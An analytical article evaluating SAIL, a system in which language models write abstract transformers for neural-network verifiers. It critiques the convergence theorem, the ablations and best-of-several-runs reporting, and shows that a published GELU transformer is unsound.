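The argument has a small flaw, because lowering the cost by strictly more than λ at each step would put the final cost below zero, which is impossible. The inequality therefore proves only that so many successful steps cannot all happen. The bigger gap is that the search must run out of successful steps before then, but this could happen either because the cost is zero or because the model has stopped finding improvements. By requiring every step to satisfy the inequality, the theorem rules out the second case by assumption: it assumes that an improvement always follows as long as the candidate is unsound.

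A language model isn't guaranteed to make a large enough improvement in any round. It can return the same faulty formula repeatedly, and the theorem doesn't count those rounds because it limits only the number of successful steps. A guarantee for the whole loop would need a minimum probability of success per round. Suppose the model has at least a 5% chance per round of producing a large enough improvement, whatever unsound candidate is in the prompt. Then 230 improvements would take at most 4,600 rounds on average. But if the model had a 5% chance per round of writing a sound transformer, repeating the same prompt with no cost function would succeed after 20 rounds on average. So convergence alone is a weak argument for the cost function. The cost function has to make success more likely in each round than a counterexample alone would, and only experiments can show whether it does.

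The second gap is between the cost in the theorem and the cost in the program. A cost of zero implies soundness only for the ideal version, which covers all inputs, but the bound of 230 steps comes from the sampled version. The ideal cost of the same HardSigmoid candidate is far higher. On [−1000, 4], the wrong line reaches 0.993 at x = −3, where the true output is 0. Wider intervals bring the error arbitrarily close to 1, but never above it. With an ideal cost of 1 and the same λ, the bound is 10,000 steps.

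For some candidates, the ideal cost is infinite. The ReLU candidate that always returns [0, 1] is wrong by u − 1 on the interval [0, u], which grows without limit as u grows. The theorem requires a finite cost, so it doesn't cover this example, which Gu and colleagues use to introduce the idea, when errors are combined by taking their maximum. Any finite sample gives a finite cost, but a sampled cost of zero no longer proves anything about inputs outside the sample.

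Sampling also interferes with the progress rule. Gu and colleagues report that randomness in the sampling sometimes produces abnormal costs, which they say the rule discards. The rule does discard costs that are too high, because those candidates don't replace the current best, but it keeps costs that are too low. With the change to half-unit spacing, the wrong HardSigmoid candidate would appear to improve by about 0.0067, 67 times the threshold, and SAIL would count this as progress. If an unsound candidate scored zero, no later candidate could replace it, because none can score below −0.0001.

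### Why the checker has the last word

These gaps are less serious because the cost doesn't decide which transformers SAIL accepts. SAIL computes costs only for candidates that ProveSound has already rejected. The talk describes the validity and soundness checks as hard constraints and the cost as a soft one. An unsound candidate with a sampled cost of zero still fails the soundness check, and a sound one passes even if it would have failed the progress rule. This can happen near the end of a search, when the current best candidate has a cost of 0.0001 or less and even a cost of zero isn't a large enough improvement to satisfy the rule.

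This order matters because a small cost doesn't make a transformer safe to use. Compilers also use abstract transformers to work out which optimisations preserve a program's meaning. In work on NiceToMeetYou, a tool that synthesises such transformers, D'Antoni notes that unsound ones have caused two widely used compilers, LLVM and GCC, to translate programs incorrectly. An error of 0.001 in one bound is enough to make a neural-network verifier certify an image wrongly if the network's two highest outputs are close together.

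A bad cost function can therefore waste SAIL's attempts by sending the model back to a poor candidate or keeping one that scored well by luck, but it cannot make SAIL accept an unsound transformer for operators that ProveSound can handle.

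## Four models compared, with and without feedback

Gu and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment to find out how much the cost function helps. They gave the same tasks to different language models, and they tested one of those models with parts of SAIL removed.

The November 2025 preprint compares four models: GPT-4o (OpenAI, May 2024), Llama 4 Maverick (Meta, April 2025), Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025). For each task, its charts show the number of generation rounds, repairs and counterexamples in the best of several runs. SAIL scores only refuted candidates, so the cost function had no effect in a run with no counterexamples.

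### HardSigmoid

All four models wrote a DeepPoly transformer for HardSigmoid.

| Model | Released | Rounds | Repairs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 28 | 39 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 40 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 succeeded at the first attempt, without any feedback. GPT-4o's result is harder to interpret, because Gu and colleagues write that it converged "within several rounds with some feedback", but their chart shows a single round. The cost curves suggest an explanation. GPT-4o's curve has four points, with costs of 0.229, 0.229, 0.137 and 0, which is one more than its number of counterexamples. Llama 4 Maverick's curve has 17 points for 16 counterexamples, and Claude Opus 4's has 10 for 9. The curves therefore seem to have one point for each candidate that ProveSound judged,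 including the final, sound one, and GPT-4o's four candidates could all have come from one batch. A model receives feedback only in the next round's prompt, so if the chart is right, GPT-4o also succeeded without feedback about soundness.

Llama 4 Maverick's curve looks more like the gradual refinement that the cost function is meant to produce. The labelled costs fall from 2.524 to 0.173, 0.067, 0.036, 0.023 and then zero. The candidate with a cost of 0.023 used a single line as both its upper and lower bound.

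Claude Opus 4's 40 rounds produced only ten candidates that ProveSound refuted or accepted, so at least 30 rounds produced none. Syntax errors explain little of this, since SAIL made only three repair calls. SAIL also skips answers it can't extract code from, and it has nothing to score when ProveSound returns neither a proof nor a counterexample. Gu and colleagues don't say which of these happened. But Claude Opus 4 had fewer candidates refuted than Llama 4 Maverick, so its high number of rounds may partly reflect how well its answers worked with SAIL's software.

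### Do stronger models need less feedback?

Gu and colleagues conclude that a strong model such as GPT-5 can write sound transformers on its own, while less capable models still need the cost function. The order of release doesn't support this, since GPT-4o came out about a year before Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 but needed far less feedback than either. If "capable" means good at writing transformers, the claim is nearly circular, because the number of rounds is the measure of that skill. Testing the claim would require a separate measure of capability and more than four models.

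It would also need more than one operator. Three of the operators in the wider experiments are really the same function at different scales. HardTanh returns its input but cuts it off at −1 and 1, and ReLU6 does the same with 0 and 6. Like HardSigmoid, both are flat, then climb in a straight line, then are flat again:

HardSigmoid(x) = (HardTanh(x/3) + 1)/2 = ReLU6(x + 3)/6

Shifting and rescaling a sound DeepPoly transformer for one of the three therefore gives a sound transformer for the others. If the number of rounds reliably measured difficulty, a model should need a similar number for each. The table gives rounds, with counterexamples in brackets.

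| Model | ReLU6 | HardSigmoid | HardTanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (1) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 (0) | 28 (16) | 75 (15) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15 (1) | 40 (9) | 45 (7) |

Llama 4 Maverick needed 1 round for ReLU6, 28 for HardSigmoid and 75 for HardTanh, which are three versions of one problem. HardTanh took the longest even though it lacks the fractions that might make HardSigmoid harder to write down than ReLU6. GPT-4o needed 1 round for HardSigmoid, but the difference between the two models there is smaller than the difference between Llama 4 Maverick's own fastest and slowest results. The charts for the other operators don't include GPT-4o, so its result could be typical or lucky.

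GPT-5's lead has better support. Gu and colleagues ran it, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 on fourteen operators in the DeepPoly domain, with these totals:

| Model | Rounds | Repairs | Counterexamples | Runs of one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 | 57 | 1 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 199 | 162 | 44 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 267 | 419 | 35 | 3 |

Across all fourteen runs, ProveSound refuted only one of GPT-5's candidates, which was for HardTanh. Another candidate passed in the same round, before GPT-5 received the counterexample, so the cost function cannot have affected any of the fourteen results.

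The round totals are less reliable than the counterexample totals because the runs seem to have had different limits. GPT-5 stopped at exactly 10 rounds for affine layers and average pooling in all three domains that Gu and colleagues tried. Many runs of the other two models stopped at exactly 15, and one stopped at 80. A run that ended at its limit may not have found a sound transformer, which would be hard to reconcile with SAIL's reported success on every operator unless other runs succeeded.

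The affine layer is the oddest case. Its transformer is one of the solved examples in the prompt, yet all three models seem to have reached their limits on it, without a single counterexample. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 didn't need any repairs either, as one would expect if they had copied the example correctly. A likely cause is that ProveSound can fail to prove a sound affine transformer, in which case the rounds would measure a weakness of the checker.

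GPT-5 still needed a lot of help with syntax. Besides DeepPoly, Gu and colleagues tested it on intervals and on DeepZ, a domain that describes each neuron by a linear expression in shared error terms. Over 42 tasks, it needed 8 counterexamples and 397 repairs, so for these operators it relied little on feedback about soundness but heavily on the validator's error messages. One task was to bound the larger of two neurons with an interval. The answer is just the larger of the two lower bounds and the larger of the two upper bounds, but GPT-5 took 8 rounds and 62 repairs, with no counterexamples. Its difficulty was evidently with ConstraintFlow's notation.

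The number of rounds also doesn't measure how much work a model does before it answers. GPT-5 can reason at length first, which GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick were not built to do. Gu and colleagues report that GPT-5's best HardSigmoid run took 297 seconds. ProveSound had verified a HardSigmoid transformer in about two seconds in earlier tests, so the model probably accounted for most of that time. It may have found and corrected its own mistakes before its answer reached SAIL, doing within one round what would otherwise have taken several rounds of outside feedback. Claude Opus 4 can also reason at length, but Gu and colleagues don't say in their description of the experiments whether they turned this on.

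Gu and colleagues kept the same four models in the June 2026 version of their paper. All four are now more than a year old, and neither version reports results for a model from 2026. Other researchers could repeat the comparison using the project's public code repository and archived evaluation scripts. The claim that feedback matters less for newer models is an extrapolation from GPT-5.

### GELU, ELU and sigmoid

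Gu and colleagues make an exception for sufficiently complex operators, where they say even a strong model needs feedback. They tested GPT-5 on GELU and ELU. GELU(x) is x multiplied by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. ELU(x) is x for positive inputs and eˣ − 1 for the rest. The preprint also included the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which the published version leaves out of this comparison.

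| Operator | Rounds | Repairs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| ELU | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 had 13 counterexamples on GELU and ELU, compared with 8 on the other 42 tasks combined. It made more mathematical mistakes on these two functions, so although it generally depends little on feedback, this is not true for every operator.

Complexity is only one possible reason. The sigmoid is also curved and contains an exponential, but GPT-5 needed no feedback for it. HardSwish has a curved middle part and a dip, and GPT-5 produced no unsound DeepPoly candidate for it in four rounds. Other circumstances made both operators easier. The prompt contains five helper functions for HardSwish, and GPT-5's sigmoid transformer uses the constants 0 and 1 as its lines when the input interval crosses zero, which gives loose bounds that are easy to make sound. Within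 the 42 tasks, GPT-5 had two counterexamples for HardSigmoid on intervals and none in DeepPoly, although the DeepPoly version requires the same two numerical bounds plus two lines. These results don't fit any simple ranking of operators by difficulty.

The feedback for GELU and ELU also differed in that it came from the researchers instead of ProveSound. The test therefore shows GPT-5 improving with help from specialists, although its final GELU transformer wrongly treats the function as monotonic. The test doesn't show how the automatic loop performs on hard operators.

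### Removing the cost function

Gu and colleagues tested the cost function most directly with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They ran Llama 4 Maverick on the fourteen DeepPoly operators with the full system, with repair but no cost function, and with neither. The table gives rounds, with counterexamples in brackets for the full system.

| Operator | Full system | Repair only | Neither |
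|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 1 (0) | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 1 (0) | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of two neurons | 1 (0) | 1 | 1 |
| Average pooling | 2 (0) | 1 | 5 |
| ReLU6 | 1 (0) | 80 | 80 |
| Smaller of two neurons | 1 (0) | 80 | 80 |
| Larger of two neurons | 2 (1) | 80 | 80 |
| Product of two neurons | 2 (2) | 80 | 80 |
| HardSigmoid | 28 (16) | 80 | 80 |
| HardSwish | 40 (10) | 80 | 80 |
| HardTanh | 75 (15) | 80 | 80 |
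| Affine layer | 15 (0) | 80 | 80 |
| Max pooling | 15 (0) | 80 | 80 |
| Min pooling | 15 (0) | 80 | 80 |

The value 80 appears to be the limit on rounds. Gu and colleagues note that most of the transformers were unsound without the cost function, and in their June 2026 talk they said that it "dramatically improves synthesis success". At first sight the table supports this, since ten operators reached the limit without the cost function.

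However, the cost function cannot explain the difference for five of those ten. The full system's runs on ReLU6, the affine layer, max pooling, min pooling and the smaller of the two neurons produced no counterexamples, so SAIL never computed a score. For the affine layer and the two pooling operators, the difference between 15 and 80 could be due only to different limits.

The results for ReLU6 and the smaller of two neurons are harder to explain. The full system finished both in the first round. Up to that point it does exactly what the repair-only version does, yet the repair-only version failed 80 rounds in a row. If those 80 rounds were independent attempts with the same prompt, the chance of success per round was probably below 4%, and first-round successes on both operators would be very unlikely. The settings may have differed in some other way, or choosing the best run may have produced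 the gap. Either way, the cost function played no part in this difference of 1 round against 80, so similar differences elsewhere are weak evidence that it helps.

The results for the other five operators do suggest that some kind of feedback helped. For the product of two neurons, the repair-only version needed 18 repairs in 80 rounds, so Llama 4 Maverick was mostly writing valid but unsound code. In the full system, it had two counterexamples and finished in the second round. For HardSigmoid, the full system made 67 generation and repair calls to the model. The repair-only version made 602 calls and still failed, so it didn't fail for lack of attempts.

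But we can't tell from the experiment which part of the feedback helped. Gu and colleagues say the repair-only version relied "solely on repair feedback", so its prompts apparently lacked the failed candidate, its counterexample and its score.

The number of repairs suggests that the failed candidate itself may matter most. For HardSigmoid, the full system needed 1.4 repairs per round and the repair-only version needed 6.5. The relative difference was larger for HardSwish (0.15 against 5.2) and HardTanh (0.2 against 4.5). A failed candidate could help prevent syntax errors because it gives the model an example of valid ConstraintFlow code for the same operator, while a score has no obvious way of doing so. Any valid candidate would provide such an example, whatever its score.

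To measure the effect of the score, the researchers would need a condition that shows the model a randomly chosen failed candidate and its counterexample, without the score. They don't describe such a condition, or one that uses the same number of model calls for fresh attempts with the original prompt. The repair-only version may come close to the second, but they don't specify what its later prompts contained, and the number of calls differed widely between settings.

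The evidence for repair is weaker than the evidence for feedback. The same ten operators reached the limit with or without repair, and the only difference was that average pooling took one round instead of five. Gu and colleagues argue that repair keeps most candidates well formed, which is plausible, but without the cost function, repair did not lead to a sound transformer for any additional operator. They did not test the cost function without repair, so the experiment also doesn't show how much repair contributes to the full system.

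The ablation covers only Llama 4 Maverick, which had more counterexamples than the other two models in the fourteen-operator comparison. The same ablation on GPT-5 would presumably show no benefit from the cost function on these operators, since the function did not affect GPT-5's results when it was available.

### The derivative of the sigmoid

The June 2026 version adds a test outside the usual verification of networks. Some properties concern a function's derivative, such as how fast a network's output can change with its input, and proving them requires bounds on derivatives. Gu and colleagues asked Llama 4 Maverick for an interval transformer for the derivative of the sigmoid,

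σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)).

Its graph is a symmetric hill that peaks at 1/4 when x = 0. On [−1, 2], the end values are about 0.197 and 0.105, so a transformer that used only the ends would miss the peak. Llama 4 Maverick's final transformer computes exact bounds by separating three cases. If the interval lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of zero, the end values are the bounds. If it crosses zero, the upper bound is 1/4 and the lower bound is the smaller end value, which gives about [0.105, 0.25] in the example.

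Llama 4 Maverick needed 25 rounds on average to reach a sound transformer. An average is more informative than a best run, but Gu and colleagues don't give the number of runs or the spread. They chose this model because they expected stronger models to handle intervals too easily to reveal the effect of the cost function. As with GELU and ELU, people checked soundness and supplied the counterexamples. The test shows that SAIL can handle a new kind of operator with human checking. It doesn't show whether the cost function shortened the search, because there was no comparison without it.

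## What the best of several runs can show

Nearly all the round counts in SAIL's evaluation come from the best of several runs. A language model chooses each piece of its answer at random from a set of likely continuations, so the same prompt can lead to a sound transformer in one run and a long series of failures in the next. Gu and colleagues therefore repeated each task "multiple times under identical configurations" and reported the best performance. They didn't give the number of repetitions in the text of their preprint, the published version, or the slides of their June 2026 talk. Their public evaluation scripts may contain a default number, but the runs used for a particular chart may not have followed it.

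The paper also doesn't define "best". It most naturally means the run with the fewest rounds, but it could mean the fastest run or the one with the fewest counterexamples, and these may be three different runs. The only average the paper reports is 25 rounds for the derivative of the sigmoid.

### How selection changes a result

If a model writes a sound transformer without feedback in 30% of runs, the probability that at least one of ten runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Researchers who publish only the best of ten runs will therefore almost always report that the model needs no feedback, although any single run has a 70% chance of needing it. For a model that succeeds in 60% of runs, the probability of at least one success in ten is 99.99%, so the best of ten runs will rarely distinguish the two models, even though the second succeeds twice as often.

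Selection also shrinks round counts. If each round succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a run takes 1/p rounds on average, which is 10 for p = 0.1. The best of n runs ends in the first round in which any of them succeeds. The probability of this in each round is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the best run takes on average

1 / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) rounds.

For p = 0.1 and five runs, this is 1/(1 − 0.9⁵), or 2.4.

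| Number of runs | Average rounds in the best run | Chance that the best run takes one round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 27% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 65% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 88% |

Every row describes the same model. A reader who doesn't know the number of runs can't tell a weak model's best result of one or two rounds from a strong model's ordinary result. Each of SAIL's prompts can include an earlier failure, so its rounds are not independent and the formula is only a rough guide to its results.

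Gu and colleagues say they repeated the runs for fairness and stability. The best of five is more stable than a single run. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 9.5 rounds to 1.9. Another team that ran the task five times would probably get a similar figure, but it would still describe the luckiest of the five runs.

Selecting the best of several runs distorts slow results less than fast ones. If "best" means fewest rounds, Llama 4 Maverick's 75 rounds on HardTanh mean that all its other runs took at least as long, which is stronger evidence of difficulty than one slow run would be. GPT-5 finished nine of fourteen DeepPoly operators in one round, but the charts don't establish that it succeeds reliably. A model with only a 10% chance of success per round would also average about nine if researchers ran it ten times on each operator and kept the best run. Llama 4 Maverick finished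 five operators in one round and Claude Opus 4 finished three, and if all the models had the same number of runs, selection alone doesn't explain GPT-5's lead.

### Measures that count every run

Two common measures use all the runs. Both appear in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), a study of how much coding agents vary from run to run. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. The stricter one, written pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If a model has made m runs at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates for any k up to m are

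pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The fraction in the first formula is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no success. Each group is a fair sample of k runs, so averaging over all the groups gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is neither too high nor too low on average. Putting the observed success rate c/m into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ seems simpler, but the result is too low on average. With three successes in ten runs, the unbiased estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 71%, while the simpler method gives 66%. The estimate of pass^3 is 1/120, or less than 1%.

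The next table gives the true values for three models with known success rates.

| Success rate | pass@3 | pass@10 | pass^3 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 97% | 3% | under 0.001% |
| 60% | 94% | 99.99% | 22% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 73% | 35% |

At k = 10, pass@k hardly separates the three models, and pass^k is close to zero for two of them. The success rate (pass@1) separates them best, if researchers estimate it from enough runs.

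### How much agents vary

Bjarnason and colleagues tested agents that combine a language model with software that lets it work through a task in many steps. They used three open-weight models, two kinds of this software and two temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's choices are). They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in which agents try to resolve real issues from software projects. Each combination's best run scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than its worst.

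In theory, a temperature of 0 removes the randomness, but rounding and the way servers group requests still make runs differ. In one example at this setting, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens (the short pieces of text a model writes one at a time). Then one run searched a single file, on the assumption that it was the right one, and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

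One of the agents, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five runs and 15.5% in all five. If it had had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, these figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. So the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Success may be just as uneven across operators in SAIL, which is a reason to measure it separately for each operator.

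An agent's overall score can also stay steady while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran the same agent five times and found an average quality score of 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. But of 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 in every run, failed one in every run, and passed the other 16 only sometimes. A chart of its best result on each case would show 31 passes out of 32.

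*ORAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on operations research problems, and few successes on its hard tasks were repeatable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, running in Claude Code, solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once in three runs, but only one in all three. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in web applications, an Opus model and a Qwen model had the same best score, 0.80. Qwen's other runs scored lower, so the best score did not show the difference in reliability.

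These agents usually take many more steps than a model that writes one short transformer, and Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify early differences. SAIL's results could therefore vary less from run to run than theirs. But Llama 4 Maverick's best runs took 1, 28 and 75 rounds on three rescaled versions of the same function, which would be surprising if its runs were consistent.

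### Producing a component and comparing models

Someone who needs one HardSigmoid transformer can run SAIL ten times, keep a sound result and ignore the failures, as long as the checker is sound. The runs may also return transformers of different precision, so the user can keep the one that certifies the most images.

The user has to pay for every run. In the example with p = 0.1, five parallel runs that all stop at the first success finish after 2.4 rounds on average, but together they use 12.2 rounds of computation. Making one attempt after another would take 10 rounds on average and use only 10 rounds of computation. The 297 seconds that Gu and colleagues report for GPT-5's best HardSigmoid run don't include the other runs.

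Comparing models means comparing their typical runs, and the best run is a poor guide to those. Publishing a single unselected run would remove the bias from picking the best one, but the result would still vary randomly from run to run. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one agent configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks. The scoring program printed three decimal places, but nobody had repeated the runs, so the lead could have been chance.

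Smaller differences take more runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting an improvement of two percentage points on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs of each agent, and an improvement of one point takes 36. This assumes typical variation, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Each of those runs covers 500 tasks, whereas a run on a single operator gives only one success or failure. By the same standards, distinguishing a success rate of 30% from one of 60% on a single operator takes about 40 runs of each model, while distinguishing 10% from 90% would take only a handful. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) is better suited to this kind of question because it uses 52 identical runs of each pairing on a single coding task.

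### When the checker makes mistakes

Keeping the best result is safe only if the checker never accepts a wrong candidate. Suppose 5% of a model's candidates are right, and the checker accepts all of these but also 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts 50 right ones and 19 wrong ones, so about 28% of the accepted candidates are wrong.

More attempts do not lower the share of accepted candidates that are wrong, and they make the user more likely to end up with a wrong component. The chance of that is 1.9% after one attempt, and 27% if the user makes up to 50 attempts and keeps the first accepted candidate. The share of accepted candidates that are wrong depends on the model and the task. It is 66% if only 1% of all candidates are right, but only 2% if half are right.

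Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect with the models of that time. They had models write short programs, checked them with the ordinary tests from two benchmarks, and then ran much more thorough tests on those that passed. The weaker the model, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. One accepted program, which was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, also turned decimals into whole numbers. The ordinary tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers. For some weak models, even the accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of attempts could have closed the gap.

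Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts to allow, assuming that accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. Even with free computation, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four models in this test. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

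Errors may matter much more in a neural-network verifier. The 2026 verification competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Under that scoring, the checker in the example would gain 500 points and lose 2,850 for every 1,000 candidates. To break even, it could accept at most about 0.35% of the wrong candidates.

Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from their argument because they assume a proof checker never accepts a wrong answer. ProveSound comes close to meeting that assumption for piecewise-linear functions. For GELU, ELU and the derivative of the sigmoid, people checked the candidates, and they accepted a GELU transformer that wrongly treats the function as monotonic. More runs increase the risk of such mistakes, because each extra wrong candidate gives a human checker another chance to miss an error.

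A checker can also fail to accept correct candidates. Stroebl and colleagues consider this less of a problem, because the user can generate more candidates. That would not help if the checker could not accept any correct answer to a task, but they were unsure whether this happens in practice. SAIL's affine layer, on which all three models seem to have used up their rounds, may be an example.

### What a sound report would contain

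Researchers who test a system like SAIL should fix the number of runs in advance, use the same number for every model and ablation, and publish it. For each operator, they should also report how many runs produced a sound transformer, with a margin of error. That margin is wide when there are few runs. At the 95% confidence level, three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and ten successes in ten runs with a rate as low as 69%.

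The share of runs that had succeeded after 1, 5, 20 and 80 rounds is clearer than an average round count, because some runs reach the 80-round limit without succeeding. Leaving those runs out of the average makes a system look faster than it is, and counting them as 80 rounds makes the average depend on where the researchers set the limit. From the shares, a reader can also work out how well the best of any number of runs would probably do.

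The other details needed to interpret these figures are:

- the exact model version, temperature, number of candidates per round and limit on rounds
- the number of candidates that were invalid, refuted, or neither proved nor refuted
- the total number of model calls and the total time, including failed runs
- the precision of the transformer from every successful run
- who or what checked soundness, and any errors found in accepted transformers later

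*SWE-Doctor* (2026), a paper on a software-repair agent, shows that part of this is feasible on a limited budget. It compares the agent with two others, each run five times on a random sample of 50 issues. The paper reports that its agent solved 54.0% of the issues on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, and 70.0% in at least one run. It also compares the shares that each agent solved in all five runs.

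Repeating SAIL's experiments would not take long. GPT-5's best runs on ReLU, ReLU6, HardSigmoid, HardSwish and HardTanh took 23 minutes in total, so ten runs of each at that speed would take less than four hours. Typical runs are presumably slower, but Gu and colleagues said in their talk that the limit was about two hours per transformer. Even if every run took that long, the fifty runs would take about 100 hours, and researchers could do many of them in parallel.

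## Checking the published transformers for soundness and precision

ProveSound verifies the soundness of most of SAIL's transformers. Gu and colleagues checked those for GELU, ELU and the derivative of the sigmoid by hand because Z3 cannot handle them. A second check of the published bounds shows that all the linear bounds are sound, as are the interval bounds for the derivative, but the numerical bounds for GELU are not.

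### The linear bounds for GELU and ELU

Gu and colleagues present these two transformers as formulas in figure captions but show HardSigmoid as ConstraintFlow code. The table lists the lines from the captions.

| Input interval | GELU lower | GELU upper | ELU lower | ELU upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l < u < 0 | 0.5x | 0 | −1 | chord |
| 0 < l < u | 0.5x | x | x | chord |
| l < 0 < u | 0.5x | chord | x | chord |

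GELU(x) = x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the standard normal cumulative probability. Φ rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero, so x and Φ(x) − ½ always have the same sign. The gap between GELU and its lower line is x·(Φ(x) − ½), so it is never negative. The upper lines 0 and x hold because Φ stays between 0 and 1.

The chord needs more care. GELU's graph bends downwards for x beyond √2 in either direction, and a chord across such a stretch lies below the graph. When the interval contains zero, however, the chord's height at x = 0 is

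(−l)·u·(Φ(u) − Φ(l)) / (u − l),

which is positive. To the right of zero, the chord is therefore at or above the line from the origin to the graph's right end. That line is x·Φ(u), which is at least x·Φ(x). To the left of zero, the chord is at or above x·Φ(l), which is also at least x·Φ(x), because x is negative there and Φ(l) is the smaller factor. So the chord is sound for every interval that contains zero.

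ELU is easier because its slope, eˣ for negative x and 1 for positive x, never decreases, so every chord lies on or above the graph. The lower lines are correct because eˣ > 0 and eˣ ≥ 1 + x. ELU also always increases, so its values at the ends of the interval are correct numerical bounds.

The captions leave out intervals that begin or end exactly at zero and intervals that consist of a single point. The formulas for the neighbouring cases also work at zero. For ELU, a program needs a separate branch for single points, because the chord's slope becomes 0/0. Such intervals are common in some tests. If only one pixel of an image may change, for example, most neurons in the first layer of a convolutional network have l = u.

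### The dip in GELU

The GELU caption also gives GELU(l) and GELU(u) as numerical bounds, on the incorrect grounds that "GeLU(𝑥) is monotonic". From left to right, GELU falls from just below zero to a minimum of about −0.17 near x = −0.75, then rises.

| Input interval | Published numerical bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|
| [−3, −1] | [−0.004, −0.159] | [−0.159, −0.004] |
| [−2, 0] | [−0.046, 0] | [−0.170, 0] |
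| [−3, 1] | [−0.004, 0.841] | [−0.170, 0.841] |
| [−0.5, 1] | [−0.154, 0.841] | [−0.154, 0.841] |

On [−3, −1], the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, so the interval is empty. A verifier that relied on these bounds could prove both that the output is above −0.1 and that it is below −0.1. Checking that l ≤ u would catch this error, but not the errors on [−2, 0] and [−3, 1], where the bounds are in the right order but miss the dip.

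The bounds are wrong for every interval of positive width that starts to the left of the minimum. If both ends were drawn at random between −3 and 3, about 61% of intervals would expose the error, and the chance that none of ten such intervals would expose it is less than 1 in 10,000. SAIL already has code that measures how far true outputs fall outside claimed bounds. Running it on sampled intervals after a person had accepted the transformer would have provided a second check and taken little extra work.

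The repair is also simple. The upper bound should be the larger of GELU(l) and GELU(u). The lower bound should be GELU(l) if the interval lies to the right of GELU's minimum, GELU(u) if it lies to the left, and a number slightly below −0.16998 if it contains the minimum.

The GELU transformer as described in the published caption is therefore unsound, but the released code may still handle the function's dip correctly.

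The error may also have had no effect on the tests of GELU networks. The affine transformer in SAIL's prompt substitutes linear bounds all the way back to the input pixels, so in a network that alternates affine layers with GELU, the verifier never uses GELU's numerical bounds. Other operators do, such as the prompt's helper for max pooling, which compares one neuron's lower bound with another's upper bound. For two GELU neurons with inputs in [−3, −1], that comparison would rank each at least as large as the other. Gu and colleagues advertised SAIL's transformers in their June 2026 talk with the words "Synthesize once, reuse forever", but a mistake that is harmless in one network could cause harm when the transformer is reused in another.

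### The HardSwish default

SAIL's default transformer for HardSwish has the same flaw. For the input [−3, 0], HardSwish is 0 at both ends, so the default gives [0, 0] as the output range. But HardSwish(−1.5) = −1.5 · 1.5 / 6 = −0.375.

In the DeepPoly version, the default uses the same two constants as its linear bounds, so substituting linear bounds back to the input would not avoid the error. A verifier using this default could certify that the output never drops below −0.1.

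SAIL never used a default, so this error cannot have affected the results. ProveSound could have found it, because HardSwish contains only multiplication, division and comparison, and the default is already written in ConstraintFlow. But SAIL's algorithm returns the default without passing it to the checker. Another default, the DeepZ version for the smaller of two neurons, has two expressions where the others in that domain have three, which the validator would presumably have flagged. Builders of such systems should run the hand-written parts through the same checks as the model's output.

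### How precise the transformers are

Gu and colleagues measured the precision of GPT-5's transformers on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Precision here is the share of correctly classified images that the verifier can certify. For MNIST, every pixel could change by up to 0.005, which is a little more than one of the 255 steps between black and white. For CIFAR-10, a single pixel could change by up to 8/255. The table gives the range of results in the DeepPoly domain, with the number of networks in brackets.

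| Operator | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.97–1.00 (7) | 0.99–1.00 (11) |
| ReLU6 | 0.51–1.00 (11) | 0.31–0.49 (6) |
| HardTanh | 0.18–0.95 (4) | 0.36–0.92 (6) |
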